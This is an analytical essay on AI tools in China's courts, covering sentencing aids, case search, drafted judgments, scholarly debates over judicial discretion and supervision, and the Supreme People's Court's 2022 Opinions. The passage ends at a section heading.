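# Human-centred design of legal AI in China's courts: the "intelligent justice" debate

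## Why Chinese courts turned to AI

Courts in China use artificial intelligence to transcribe hearings, find earlier cases, check evidence, suggest sentences and, since 2024, write first drafts of the reasoning in judgments. Most of this work belongs to the official "smart courts" programme, which the Supreme People's Court (SPC), the country's highest court, has directed for about a decade. The SPC has said repeatedly that the software only assists and that a judge decides. Scholars and lawyers disagree about whether the judge still decides in substance when starting from a program's choice of cases, its estimate of a sentence or its draft text, and about which designs would ensure that the judge does.

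"Intelligent justice" is one translation of 智慧司法 (*zhihui sifa*), a term that the University of Cologne's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026) renders as "smart justice" and traces to 2016. Nyu Wang and Michael Yuan Tian used "intelligent justice" in the title of a 2022 paper on human-centred legal AI in China. Human-centred design means building a system so that the people who decide and the people affected can understand its results, refuse or correct them, and answer for them. This is stricter than the "people-oriented" approach in the SPC's plans, which has mostly meant convenient service. A litigant may find an online court convenient but be unable to see or contest what the software showed the judge.

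### Courts, judges and their superiors

China has four levels of court: basic courts in counties and urban districts, intermediate courts in cities, a high court in each province, and the SPC in Beijing. The three lower levels handle nearly all cases. *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report* (Zhu and Finder, 2026) annotates SPC president Zhang Jun's March 2026 report to the national legislature. Courts nationwide took in 37.486 million trial and enforcement matters in 2025, of which the SPC took 29,154. Civil and commercial disputes made up 61% of the total, enforcement 29% and criminal cases only 4%. The best-known court AI comes from criminal justice, but the typical judge who might use such tools handles mostly civil cases.

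The Supreme People's Court (SPC) steers the lower courts mainly by writing rules and choosing example cases. *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* (Zhu and Finder, 2026) counts 15 judicial interpretations (general rules on how to apply the law, which no lower court may issue), 20 "guiding cases" and 641 "typical cases" for 2025. The SPC also runs a question-and-answer service for judges with over 890,000 recorded responses, most of which are not public.

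Chinese judges look first to statutes and interpretations. Earlier judgments do not bind later courts as precedents do in England, but some carry much more weight than others. Guiding cases rank highest. Susan Finder's blog, Supreme People's Court Monitor, explains that the "reference cases" in a database the Supreme People's Court opened in early 2024 rank next. A program that shows a judge similar cases therefore supplies something weaker than law, and how much weaker depends on who monitors the judge's departures from those cases.

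Within each court, judges answer to division heads, vice-presidents and a president. Until the mid-2010s, a draft judgment often took effect only after one of these leaders had signed it. *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) describes this arrangement as opaque and open to abuse. The judicial responsibility system replaced it. Its founding text, the Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院关于完善人民法院司法责任制的若干意见* (2015) (opinions on improving that system), sets out the principle that those who hear a case decide it and those who decide it answer for it. Leaders could no longer sign judgments in cases they had not heard, and had to record any intervention. Judges became answerable for life for the quality of their rulings.

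The same text lists Party leadership as the first principle of the reform, ahead of independent adjudication, and gives court leaders a duty to supervise. They may ask a judge to report on a case if it involves a group dispute that could affect social stability, if it is complicated and has a large social impact, if the result may conflict with a decision of the same or a higher court, or if someone has accused the judge of misconduct. Papagianneas finds the two halves of the reform contradictory. He reports that many leaders held back from supervising because it might count as unlawful interference, but worried that rulings were becoming less consistent.

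In November 2021 the SPC tried to settle the matter with guidance on these "four types of cases". *Guidance on the Special Handling of Four Types of Cases*, by Finder and Papagianneas, describes them as politically or socially sensitive. A leader may read the file, attend the hearing, ask the judge to reconsider, or send the case to the adjudication committee, the court's highest internal decision-making body.

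Control has tightened further since 2023, as the SPC has promoted review by court leaders (阅核, *yuehe*) and quality indicators for trials. In *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑*, a study of trial management in Chinese courts, Fan (2025) accepts that there was a case for some counterweight once power had passed down to judges. But he warns that the new controls can weaken the responsibility system, reduce the hearing to a formality, and replace consistency of legal principle with consistency with policy. In a companion article on why leaders supervise, *院庭长审判监管权的机制与动因*, Fan (2025) points to their role in applying judicial policy to individual cases, meeting the court's performance targets and keeping rulings uniform.

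Most cases are routine, and a single judge decides them without a Party official dictating the outcome. The Party leads the courts largely through policy and through court leaders, who are Party members with political duties of their own. Judicial independence in China protects a judge from outside agencies and individuals, but not necessarily from the panel or the adjudication committee. Superiors already monitored and scored judges, and sometimes redirected them, before courts adopted AI, so any judgement about what AI takes away from judges has to account for this.

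### What the courts wanted from the software

Workload is the most obvious reason. Zhuhao Wang, who teaches evidence law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the AI Now Institute that personnel reform had reduced the number of judges, pay was low, and few trained lawyers wanted the job because everyone knew how hard judges worked. Courts nationwide received 10.8% more cases in 2025 than the year before. Zheng's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* cites figures from the city's intermediate court which imply that a Shenzhen judge handled about 495 cases in 2024, or roughly two every working day.

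Case counts are an imperfect measure of judges' workload, however. In *人民法院改革取向的审视与思考*, an essay on the direction of court reform, Gu observes that court statistics can count what the parties regard as one lawsuit as several cases, with separate numbers for the jurisdiction dispute, the first trial, the appeal and the request for a retrial. Some courts also split claims that they could have heard together, even while complaining of overload. Gu calls this the pursuit of "judicial GDP". The pressure on judges may well be real, but a rising count overstates it by an unknown amount, and the same doubt applies to any measure of productivity in cases per judge.

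Judges also rule differently on similar facts. According to Papagianneas, when the high court of Jiangxi province explained why it had built a digital management platform, it conceded that its rulings were not consistent enough and that this endangered its credibility. The responsibility system may have made rulings less consistent, since the leaders who once harmonised drafts no longer signed them. However, this evidence comes from court managers' complaints, which do not measure how inconsistent the rulings were.

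In criminal justice, the worry was wrongful conviction. Chinese courts are administratively weaker than the police, and Papagianneas (2024), in *Smart courts, smart justice?*, explains that judges find it hard to contest police evidence. Acquittals are very rare. Zhu and Finder report that 294 people were declared not guilty in 2025. Shanghai's "206 System", developed by the city's high court with the speech-recognition company iFlytek, was an attempt to identify weak case files earlier. The University of Oxford's *China*, a country page in an inventory of AI in criminal justice, cites official media reports that blamed wrong decisions on weak or illegal evidence, insufficient examination of evidence, and differences among the people handling cases. Such software could put judges in a stronger position against the police, but it also made more work for police and prosecutors, who resisted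 it.

Zhuhao Wang cites public distrust as another reason. The SPC first responded with openness, putting judgments and live hearings online from 2013. By November 2022 the judgments website held over 137 million decisions. But the SPC had begun to scale the site back in 2021, and Papagianneas cites research that found large-scale removal of criminal and administrative cases, often sensitive ones. Many of the later AI tools draw on this archive or others like it, so cases the courts don't publish can also be missing from searches for similar cases.

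Cost mattered too. Judicature International's *How Technology is Changing Justice in China*, which summarises research by Zhiyu Li and Benjamin Chen, mentions more cost-effective options for litigants. Wang gives the example of preserving a web page as evidence, which may cost 1,000 yuan through a notary but may cost only one yuan through the courts' blockchain service.

The SPC also openly wanted to see what lower courts were doing. In 2016 Zhou Qiang, its president at the time, asked for systems that would "leave traces throughout the trial and enforcement process". Once every step takes place on a platform, a court president can check who did what and when, and a higher court can check the courts below it. The Jiangxi platform was also meant to find sensitive cases that registry staff had failed to report. Papagianneas concludes that automation gives political supervision a more regular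 form without openly setting the law aside. He relies mostly on official reports about two model systems, which are good evidence of what court leaders wanted but much weaker evidence of how judges behave under such systems. Still, the reports show why "assistance" is an incomplete description, since logs that reduce clerks' paperwork also let superiors follow every case a judge handles.

### From online judgments to drafted ones

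According to the University of Oxford inventory, the first experiment came in 2006, when a district court in Zibo, Shandong province, introduced sentencing software it had developed with a technology company. National work began in 2013 with the first five-year plan of the Supreme People's Court (SPC) for digitising the courts and the launch of the judgments website. The term "smart court" first appeared in the SPC's annual report in 2016. That year the SPC also launched Faxin, a database of laws and cases that later gained an automatic search for similar cases.

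In April 2017, the Supreme People's Court (SPC) told all courts to speed up the building of smart courts. Later that year, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set goals for AI in every field. Also in 2017, Shanghai developed the 206 System, and Hangzhou opened an Internet Court that used Alibaba technology to hear online disputes entirely online. Beijing and Guangzhou opened their own Internet Courts in 2018. According to the Jamestown Foundation, an Alibaba "AI assistant judge" debuted in a Hangzhou district court in September 2019.

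Papagianneas calls this pattern fragmented experimentation, in which central authorities set principles and local courts experiment, usually with a private partner. This produced many systems quickly, but it also left courts with incompatible standards and very uneven equipment, so claims about "Chinese court AI" based on one city may not hold elsewhere.

In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court issued its Opinions on AI in the judicial field. Under their assistive principle, AI output is only a reference and may never replace a judge's decision. The Opinions also set targets for 2025 and 2030. In the English text at China Justice Observer, the 2030 target includes a lighter administrative load for judges, safeguards against corruption and support for "social governance". The new rules thus kept the older mixture of help and oversight.

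The programme continued after Zhou Qiang's presidency ended, though Zhuhao Wang had wondered whether it would. In June 2024 Shenzhen's courts completed a system that uses a language model and covers civil, administrative and criminal cases, and in November 2024 the SPC released a legal language model under the Faxin name. The SPC has since built Shenzhen's functions into its national case-handling platform. By September 2026, 23 intermediate and basic courts in 11 provinces were trying them out, according to Sina's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026), a Guizhou broadcaster's post about the Shenzhen system. The post reads like publicity and promises gradual national expansion, but 23 courts is a modest number compared with the more than two thousand that, by Wang's estimate, had automatic transcription several years earlier.

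Official language has grown more guarded over the same period. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that Zhang Jun warned in his March 2026 speech that relying on algorithms could compromise judicial fairness.

### How near the tools come to the decision

A speech transcript and a draft judgment raise different questions about who decides a case. The table orders the main tools by how directly they contribute to the ruling, starting with the most clerical.

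| Task | What the software produces | Example | What remains for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription and filing | Hearing records, completed forms, electronic delivery of documents | iFlytek's speech recognition | All questions of fact and law |
| Search | Statutes and similar earlier cases | Faxin | Deciding which cases are really alike, and what follows |
| Evidence checks | Notices of missing or defective items | 206 System | Weighing the evidence |
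| Suggested outcomes | A likely sentence, or an alert that a draft departs from similar rulings | Xiao Baogong sentencing software; Jiangsu's deviation alerts | Accepting, adjusting or rejecting the result |
| Drafted reasoning | Text that sets out findings and legal argument | Shenzhen's system | Checking, rewriting and signing the text |

A drunk-driving case illustrates the fourth row. The judge selects factors such as the blood alcohol level and the damage caused, and the program displays the average sentence in past cases with similar factors. The judge may ignore this average. With a deviation alert, the judge first decides on a sentence. The program then compares it with its own prediction and displays a warning if the gap exceeds a fixed threshold.

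One product can occupy several rows. The 206 System has 26 functions, according to one description, including evidence checks, references for judges during the hearing and, in cases under summary procedure, automatic generation of judgments. Functions further from the ruling can still do harm. A search that misses the one case in the defendant's favour can affect the result more than a clumsy draft that the judge discards.

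### How the technology works, and how it goes wrong

To find similar cases, Faxin's system extracts the legal relationship, the facts, the points in dispute and the legal basis from a digital file, and assembles them into what its makers call a "portrait" of the case. It then looks for decided cases that match and sorts them by authority, with guiding cases first.

Many newer search systems compare whole passages instead. A model converts each text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar vectors. The program then compares the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*, commonly with the formula (*a*·*b*)/(|*a*||*b*|), which gives 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a simplified example with two numbers per vector, a new case at (0.9, 0.1) scores about 0.99 against an old case at (0.8, 0.2) and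 about 0.22 against one at (0.1, 0.9), so the program ranks the first old case higher.

Such a score measures how similar the texts of two cases are, which is only a rough guide to how similar the cases are legally. Two loan disputes may match in almost every sentence but differ in whether the borrower's signature was genuine, which decides the case.

A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to generate text. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next word fragment in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to make the right continuation more probable. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers. In use, the model takes in a question or a case file, calculates a probability for every possible next fragment, adds one of them to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. This can produce fluent legal prose,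 but no step checks whether a cited article exists. False content that a model presents as fact, such as an invented law or case, is called a hallucination, and it tends to look exactly like the correct content around it.

Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual remedy. The system first searches a trusted database, such as one of current statutes and published cases, and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input along with the question. The model then answers from that material, ideally with references that a reader can open. This makes errors rarer and easier to trace, but the search may still return a repealed provision or miss the right one, and the model may still cite a real source for a claim that the source does not support.

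Whether such a mistake does harm depends on the person who reads the draft. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Zhuhao Wang compares AI to an entry-level law clerk, whose suggestions are useful but risky to rely on habitually. A judge with enough time can check a clerk's work, but one who has to finish two cases a day has more reason to want a finished draft and less time to check it.

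## Arguments over judges' discretion and equal treatment

Judicial discretion is the freedom the law leaves a judge to weigh evidence, interpret rules and choose among lawful outcomes. Chinese lawyers argued about how much of it judges should have long before courts bought software. In 1993 Ji Weidong, now a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, complained that Chinese criminal law had traditionally fixed punishments so tightly that it suppressed judges' choice as well as their arbitrariness. He added that if earlier lawmakers had had computers, they might have written a program for automatic sentencing. Ji (2021) quotes this remark with some surprise in *The Change of Judicial Power in China in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, because the Shandong district court had introduced its sentencing software in 2006.

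### The case for narrowing the range

Put together, the supporters' reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Courts should treat like cases alike.
2. Judges in China often decide like cases differently, and often for bad reasons such as bribery, prejudice or inexperience.
3. A program that compares each case with many earlier ones makes results vary less.
4. Therefore courts that use the program are fairer.

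One can value consistent rulings without favouring AI. Courts owe the same treatment to people who did the same thing, and people can plan around results they can predict. *Towards Smarter and Fairer Justice* (Papagianneas, 2021), a review of Chinese scholarship on smart courts, reports that several authors treat consistent outcomes as a precondition of judicial fairness for these reasons.

Ji, a critic of computer sentencing, largely accepts the second premise. He writes that abuse of discretion, corruption and wrong judgments had badly shaken public confidence. Wang Jiandong, the president of the Shandong court, said that judges in its rural, mountainous area generally had weak professional skills and often abused their discretion. Ji thinks the attempt to hold them to a common standard deserves credit. Papagianneas adds another cause of inconsistency, the vagueness of Chinese laws, which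 complicates the premise. Two honest judges can read a vague article differently without either behaving badly, and in such cases a clearer article might help more than a program.

The third premise is a factual claim, and so far there is little evidence for it. For *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts*, Papagianneas and Junius (2023) studied the programme's official documents. They expect judges to feel pressure to follow Faxin's recommendations, but acknowledge that there is no empirical proof that the system makes outcomes more consistent.

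Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because less variation means more fairness only if the variation that disappears was mostly error and the result judges move towards is roughly right.

### Which differences are mistakes

Sentencing can become more consistent but less fair. In a hypothetical example, the right sentence for a certain theft is 8 months if the thief has tried to make amends and 16 months if not. The two situations are equally common, and the court's database doesn't record amends. Judges working alone miss the right sentence by 3 months, as often too harshly as too leniently, so the average sentence in the database is 12 months. If every judge instead imposes that average, sentences become uniform, but each is wrong by 4 months.

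If the judges had been missing by 6 months, imposing 12 months every time would have been an improvement. But a judge who usually misses by 3 months, and who moves halfway from their own figure towards 12, will miss by only 2 months on average. An average can therefore be useful information even where it would make a bad rule, as long as the judge still looks at the defendant. This is a decent argument for assistance, but it depends on judges moving only part of the way towards the average.

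The example assumes that judges err equally towards harshness and leniency. If all judges are too harsh by the same amount, the average is too harsh, and comparing a draft with that average will never reveal the problem.

Courts cannot check their sentences against a list of correct ones. When sentences in similar cases differ, a workable test is whether the judge could openly give the reason in the judgment. A judge can write that the defendant repaid the victim, but not that the defendant's cousin knows the court president. However, this test leaves many cases unsettled. Ji argues that standardised sentencing neglects the local knowledge and context that judges need to understand what happened. When two counties treat the same conduct differently, people may disagree about whether this is a sensible response to local conditions or unequal treatment under a single national law.

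Papagianneas describes a disagreement over judges' discretion between two Chinese scholars, both writing in 2018. Wu asks how much discretion judges should have and whether computers should regulate it, and favours restricting it to achieve consistency. Qian replies that this would hamper the courts' role in interpreting the law and turn them into another law enforcement agency.

"Consistency" can also mean either similar outcomes in similar cases or the same procedure in every case in this literature. Objections based on judges' discretion apply mostly to the first meaning. For example, a program that reminds every judge to let both sides comment on each document makes procedure more uniform without limiting judges' freedom to decide what the document proves.

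### Ji Weidong on sentencing and evidence

Ji's first objection to computer sentencing concerns cases where two valid rules conflict. A judge then needs a further principle to rank the rules, and Ji doubts that software can represent such principles properly, although it can match facts to the conditions in a rule and measure how closely a case resembles earlier ones. He thinks the difficulty is especially great in China, where statutes are brief, important terms such as "reasonable" are not clearly defined, and local and departmental regulations often contradict each other.

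He also defends the free evaluation of evidence, under which no law fixes in advance the weight of a confession or witness statement, and the judge decides according to a reasoned inner conviction. Papagianneas reports a more detailed version of the worry from a 2018 article by Cheng. To automate the evaluation, programmers have to give each type of evidence a weight and set a threshold for a verdict. Officials preparing a case could then assemble exactly the items that reach the threshold, leaving the judge little choice but to convict. Cheng's argument is strong against scoring evidence but much weaker against a program that only reports a missing signature, because such a notice assigns no weight to anything.

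Defenders of mechanised sentencing sometimes cite the United States' federal sentencing guidelines. Ji rejects the comparison. He regards the guidelines as closer to a manual on how to exercise discretion, with openly stated policies (giving priority to relief for victims, for example) and constitutional review of the whole. A defence lawyer can challenge a stated policy more easily than an average.

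Ji strongly supports court software that reduces the burden of searching and helps judges avoid omissions. He objects when courts require judges to base their decisions on the output or let software generate judgments automatically. Some of his technical criticism is dated because it concerns expert systems built from hand-written rules, which can run into useless loops or meaningless searches when their vocabulary is too small. Language models fail in other ways. He also opens with the claim that AI will soon surpass human intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with his view that software cannot rank competing rules. His arguments about institutions don't depend on either point and have held up better.

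### What past judgments leave out

Software trained on earlier judgments also learns the errors in them. Ji warns that it can unintentionally entrench these errors and even magnify some of them. He mentions serious problems with the quality of Chinese legal data, including figures falsified to improve performance results. He also fears that courts will stop discovering new rights and adapting old rules, because statistics don't show whether a judge departed from the pattern for a good or bad reason.

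Supporters can answer that judges without computers learn from the same past. Young judges pick up the habits of older ones, and nobody can inspect those habits. A database at least makes it possible to check whether, say, migrants receive longer sentences than locals for the same offence, and to correct the reference figures if they do. This is a good answer where a court carries out such checks and publishes them. Without them, a habit that individual judges might have dropped one by one acquires the look of a national standard. (A drafting program that starts from the judge's own provisional view could have a different fault and echo that judge's bias.)

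A related objection is that a written judgment presents the grounds that support the result, which may not be everything that produced it. Papagianneas cites Feng and Hu (2018), who say that the visible parts of the smart court are open but what happens behind them is obscure, and that other elements also influence how Chinese courts decide. A court leader may have asked the judge to reconsider, or the adjudication committee may have settled the matter. Ji suggests more broadly that tacit knowledge, which experienced judges have but can't fully put into words, may mark the limit of what these systems can do.

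Hidden influences on judgments ought not to count, but their absence from the data can still do harm because the outcomes they produced remain. If well-connected defendants received lighter sentences and also tended to hire private lawyers, a program trained on the judgments might link the leniency to the lawyers and recommend light sentences for anyone with a private lawyer. Courts can reduce the problem by using full case files, which contain more than published judgments do, but these may also omit hidden influences such as a telephone call.

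### Reasons, and someone to persuade

Ji would object to a judge who simply adopted the program's suggestion, even if it were accurate. In his account, judges earn their authority through strict selection, open procedure, contested argument and the possibility of review. He writes that the rule of law works by convincing people and not by forcing them. He fears that big data will become the "guillotine" of courtroom debate, because nobody will bother to argue once the software has settled the answer.

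According to this argument, a court owes the losing party reasons, and giving them respects the party only if a good counter-argument could have changed the result. A recommendation that a program calculates from the file before the hearing doesn't reflect what the party says there. If the judge adopts it regardless, the hearing could not have changed the result.

The argument depends on the word "regardless", because a judge who reads the recommendation and then listens may still change their mind. The hearing may also improve if the parties can see the same earlier cases and dispute whether they are similar. According to Papagianneas, supporters in the Chinese literature expect more broadly that a fully visible procedure will encourage courts to follow the rules and make the public more willing to accept the results. He also reports the opposing view, that learning algorithms change with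 experience until their developers no longer know how they work. That description fits software that keeps learning while in use. Many models stay fixed after training but are still opaque, because their output depends on a huge number of values that have no legal meaning individually. In either case, a court can publish every procedural step and still be unable to explain why the program recommended one outcome over another.

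Another reply is that a judge who has instructions from a superior is not open to persuasion either. Fan has warned that the new management controls can make the hearing meaningless even without AI. The comparison with existing practice is fair, and critics should measure the software against real courts rather than imaginary ones. But a litigant may still have a claim to a judge who listens.

### Responsibility and control

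Officials answer most of these worries by saying that the judge remains responsible. According to Caixin's summary, China's top judge held in March 2026 that judges alone, not algorithms, bear judicial responsibility. Ji had already questioned whether this can work in practice. He argues that if software generates judgments or corrects departures from the usual result, the judge and the company that processes the data are in effect deciding together, and the boundary between their powers blurs. He expects judges under time pressure to eventually rely heavily on generated text, even if it is officially only a reference.

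Papagianneas describes a disagreement among Chinese scholars over whether the technology makes it easier or harder to hold judges to account. Gao (2019) argues that judges will find it harder to avoid responsibility when the system records who made the decision at each step. Ji, Long and Cheng answer that a judge can still shift the blame by deferring to the algorithm. Both could be right, because the log can record that a judge clicked "accept" without showing whether they read the page first.

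Lifelong accountability may strengthen the effect by giving judges a reason not to use their own judgment. Papagianneas and Junius note that a judge who departs from the consensus might damage their career. If so, a cautious judge may follow the usual result even when they think the suggestion is mistaken. If that result turns out to be wrong, the judge can point out that most colleagues would have done the same, a defence they would not have if they had departed from it.

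Judges have always relied on clerks and expert witnesses, so demanding that they personally produce everything they sign would be too strict. A better test is whether they have time to check the material prepared for them and can reject it without a penalty. Only observation can show whether Chinese judges who use AI have both.

### Who writes the standard

Somebody has to choose which facts a program extracts and how large a departure triggers a warning. Ji warns that justice could become hostage to whoever processes the data. He notes that courts outsource much of this work and that the law does not define the role of data departments and engineers. In *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, Chen quotes the law professor Zhang Linghan, who similarly warns against "the erosion of judicial power by technology companies and capital". Zhang is concerned that judges' discretion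 is narrowing and that private firms gain influence as it does.

Companies also own much of the code. Papagianneas describes an analysis by Li and Wang (2019) of "strategic cooperation" between courts and private developers. Li and Wang worry that developers will end up determining outcomes because their technology dominates the process. It is also hard to claim that automation makes the court more transparent as long as the code is a company's intellectual property. Papagianneas also reports a worry that judges who are good with computers might gain authority over colleagues in the same court who know more law.

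Statutes and the SPC's interpretations also bind judges, and few people would call this an erosion of judicial power. But the interpretations are published, so lawyers can quote and criticise them. Courts could make software more like these interpretations if they owned the code, published the criteria and let judges approve changes.

Public ownership would not limit the power of court administrators, though. Papagianneas and Junius describe a platform at the intermediate court in Yibin that screens incoming cases for keywords and sends the sensitive ones to court leaders, who must review them. Whoever edits the keyword list therefore influences which judges' cases the leaders review.

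According to Papagianneas and Junius, the legal scholar Zheng Ge was among the few to recognise that smart courts belong to a wider effort to strengthen hierarchical control and to standardise judging through a formalism that algorithms reinforce. He thinks China is moving towards a case-law system powered by algorithms. Such a system would be unusual. An English precedent binds later courts because of its legal reasoning, so a lawyer can argue that the reasoning doesn't apply to a new case. A statistical pattern contains no reasoning, and its authority comes from the number of judges who did the same thing and from the superiors who expect it to continue. Zheng's position doesn't fit neatly on either side of the debate over court AI, because it explains how the software could deliver both the uniformity that supporters promise and the control that opponents fear.

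### Why the Chinese literature is mostly favourable

Papagianneas searched China's main academic database in November 2019 and collected 55 articles by 64 authors. Four-fifths of the authors worked at universities, 17% at courts or other judicial bodies, and the rest at Communist Party schools. He sorted their arguments under efficiency, consistency, transparency and supervision, and judicial fairness.

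He found near consensus that smart courts improve efficiency, with very little discussion of whether speed might harm anything else. One author, Pan, wrote that "judicial efficiency is judicial justice in a sense". Most authors also expected procedure and outcomes to become more consistent, but they disagreed about whether this would be good for justice. Many described the fairness of smart courts as a double-edged sword, though the overall assessment was positive.

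Papagianneas explains this by what the authors thought courts were for. Many of them saw courts mainly as government institutions that settle disputes, carry out central policy and keep society stable. On this view, efficiency, consistency and transparency are valuable because they help courts do this work, and a faster, more uniform court is plainly better. An author who thinks courts exist chiefly to protect individuals against the state has more reason to ask what is lost when courts work faster. In his later thesis, Papagianneas also points to the Party's ideological attraction to measurement and automation, which he thinks has shaped the views of China's intellectual elite as well. He describes a conviction that automation can turn the administration of justice into a real science.

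This explanation is plausible, and it accounts for the odd lack of discussion about the drawbacks of efficiency. But it is still an inference from the articles' text, and their timing suggests a simpler explanation. About 85% of the articles appeared in 2018 and 2019, just after the SPC launched the policy, and only six included a case study, a survey or visits to courts. Much of the praise was therefore for plans. Papagianneas also left out articles that nobody had cited, which may have removed some dissent. The review covers nothing written after 2019, so it can't show what Chinese scholars think of language models that draft judgments.

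### What the SPC means by fairness

Papagianneas and Junius coded SPC opinions, rules, development plans and white papers, together with case studies by local courts and other official accounts, to find out what "fairness" means in them. They identified three procedural goals: internal accountability, so that superiors can see what judges do; the same procedure in every case; and letting the public see the courts at work. They also identified three goals concerning results, which were the Party's legitimacy, social stability and convenience for users.

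Papagianneas and Junius's main finding is that, in the SPC's documents, procedure serves results that the Party has already defined. Many legal theories, by contrast, value fair procedure partly because people disagree about what a fair result is. The SPC speaks of the "organic unification" of procedural and substantive fairness, a stock official expression for joining ideas that might otherwise conflict. Public visibility is one example, since citizens may watch the courts and report abuse, but the power to discipline a judge stays inside the Party-led system.

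On this understanding, closer supervision is a form of fairness. A case study of a platform in Hebei province describes letting fairness shine through by locking the judiciary in "a systemic cage". The Yibin court similarly presented its keyword screening as a safeguard against unfairness. On this reasoning, if court leaders are going to intervene in certain cases, it is fairer for them to do so under fixed conditions and leave a record.

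Critics and reformers disagree about what happens when a judge changes a draft sentence after receiving a deviation alert. Critics who start from judicial independence will say that the judge had already decided and that a system controlled by the judge's superiors then pushed them to change the decision. Reformers who start from hierarchical supervision assume that a superior was always entitled to question the draft, and they see the alert as replacing a private word with a rule that applies to everyone. The University of Cologne's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) quotes a provincial high court that described the shift as one "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person", which can be read as either criticism or praise.

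Papagianneas and Junius fault much of the English-language research, including Wang and Tian's work on intelligent justice, for treating the loss of discretion as an unfortunate side effect when the reformers may have intended it. Their argument is persuasive about motives, but it can't settle whether the reform is good, since a government can intend a bad result. The disagreement also isn't simply between China and the West, since Ji and Qian are Chinese scholars who defend discretion in Chinese debates. Under the SPC's own responsibility system, those who hear a case should decide it, so critics can hold the courts to that standard without importing a foreign one.

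Papagianneas and Junius interpreted the official texts with the help of earlier scholarship on Leninist ideology, which makes them more likely to find what that scholarship describes. For example, the SPC's rules on online litigation require a party's informed consent and allow the party to withdraw it later. Papagianneas and Junius see this mainly as a way to appease litigants, and add that the state can suspend such rights when it wants to. They may be right about the motive, but a litigant who prefers a physical courtroom can still use the right. They also acknowledge that official texts reveal little about what judges and litigants consider fair.

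### Disputes that evidence can settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could check. They could study whether similar cases have more similar outcomes after a court installs the software, and whether judges give up decisions they still believe in. They could also compare the reference figures with full case files to look for a shared bias, or find out who sets the thresholds and who can see the alerts. Gao expects records to reduce shirking, and Ji expects judges to hide behind the algorithm. Both are predictions about behaviour.

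Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. Someone who believes that litigants have a right to a judge open to persuasion will not give up that belief if the software proves accurate. Proof that the software helps court leaders supervise judges will not trouble people who think leaders should do so. Wu and Qian could agree on every measurement and still disagree about how much discretion judges should have.

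The hardest question is which differences between judgments are errors, because the answer depends on both facts and values. Researchers can count how often judges depart from the usual result, but they have to decide what justifies a departure before they can call one an error. If they count every departure as an error, they have already assumed Wu's position.

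## What official rules say about the judge's role

Only a few documents support the official assurance that judges still decide and remain responsible. The University of Oxford inventory records no dedicated Chinese legislation on AI in criminal justice and describes training in the tools as neither mandatory nor systematic. The SPC has issued policy documents, and Shenzhen's intermediate court has published guidelines with research institutions. These texts set out what courts should do, so they cannot show whether judges follow them.

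### The 2022 Opinions

The main national rules are the *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, issued by the Supreme People's Court (SPC). They have 20 articles and took effect on 8 December 2022. China Justice Observer classifies them as judicial policy, so they rank below the SPC's judicial interpretations. Lower courts still have good reason to follow them because the SPC directs their technology. But the Opinions give parties no way to complain about a breach and set no penalties.

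The table lists the main provisions. The Chinese text often has no grammatical subject, so some entries in the second column are inferences about who owes the duty.

| Provision | Who must do what | Can a litigant enforce it? | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and legality (art. 3) | Courts and suppliers must use lawful products and protect state secrets, data and privacy | No; a privacy claim would need another law | The article bans unlawful products but sets no penalty |
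| Fairness (art. 4) | Courts must ensure that products don't discriminate and that faulty data or models don't distort a trial | Not directly; a party can appeal against the judgment on ordinary grounds | Nothing specific |
| Assistive principle (art. 5) | Judges must decide; courts must let users refuse AI tools or stop using them | A litigant can refuse tools meant for litigants, but has no stated right to refuse the judge's tools | The decision-maker answers for the ruling |
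| Transparency (art. 6) | Developers and courts must open systems to review and explain their functions and limits | No stated right to see the explanation | Nothing specific |
| Public order and morals (art. 7) | Courts must set up procedures for managing risks, handling emergencies and tracing responsibility | No | An investigation, with no named penalty |
| Permitted uses (arts. 8–12) | Courts should support the listed tools and look for new ones | No | Nothing specific; these articles mostly encourage |
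| Review of systems (art. 20) | Courts should use ethics committees, compliance reviews and security assessments | No stated right to request a review or read the result | Nothing specific |

Article 4 requires AI products to be free from discrimination and prejudice but does not specify who must ensure this, so the supplier, the court's technology department and the judge could each assume that one of the others has checked. The article also provides no test, and the Opinions do not require anyone to compare how a tool treats different groups.

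### Who decides, and who may refuse

Under the assistive principle in article 5, AI output may serve only as a reference, however far the technology advances. In the Chinese original, judicial personnel make the ruling, a "trial organisation" exercises the power to judge, and whoever makes the ruling bears the responsibility. The English version uses "the judicature" and "adjudicative authorities", which obscures who can decide a case. In Chinese court law, a trial organisation may be a single judge, a panel or the adjudication committee. A court therefore complies with article 5 when the committee decides a case, even if most of its members never attended the hearing.

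The same article also allows AI results to serve as a reference for the "supervision and management" of trials. A judge may therefore dismiss a deviation alert as irrelevant, and a court leader may still ask the judge for an explanation because of the same alert. Both comply with the rule because both have used the output as a reference.

All users may choose whether to accept help from AI and may stop using it at any time, so a judge who distrusts a drafting tool can close it and write the judgment alone. But article 10 lists deviation alerts under court management, next to automatic checks for irregular conduct and corruption risks. The user of such a tool is arguably the manager, in which case the judge has no clear right to switch it off. No article prohibits a court from counting refusals in a judge's appraisal, or from setting a caseload that judges can manage only with the software.

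Litigants are users when they ask a court's chatbot a question or have a program estimate their chances, and they can decline to use either. When a judge consults AI, the judge is the user, so the litigants don't have that choice. One can defend this because parties have never had a say in which textbook or clerk a judge consults. The defence is weaker when the software produces something about a party personally, such as a likely sentence, which the party might want to correct.

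### Almost every task is open to AI

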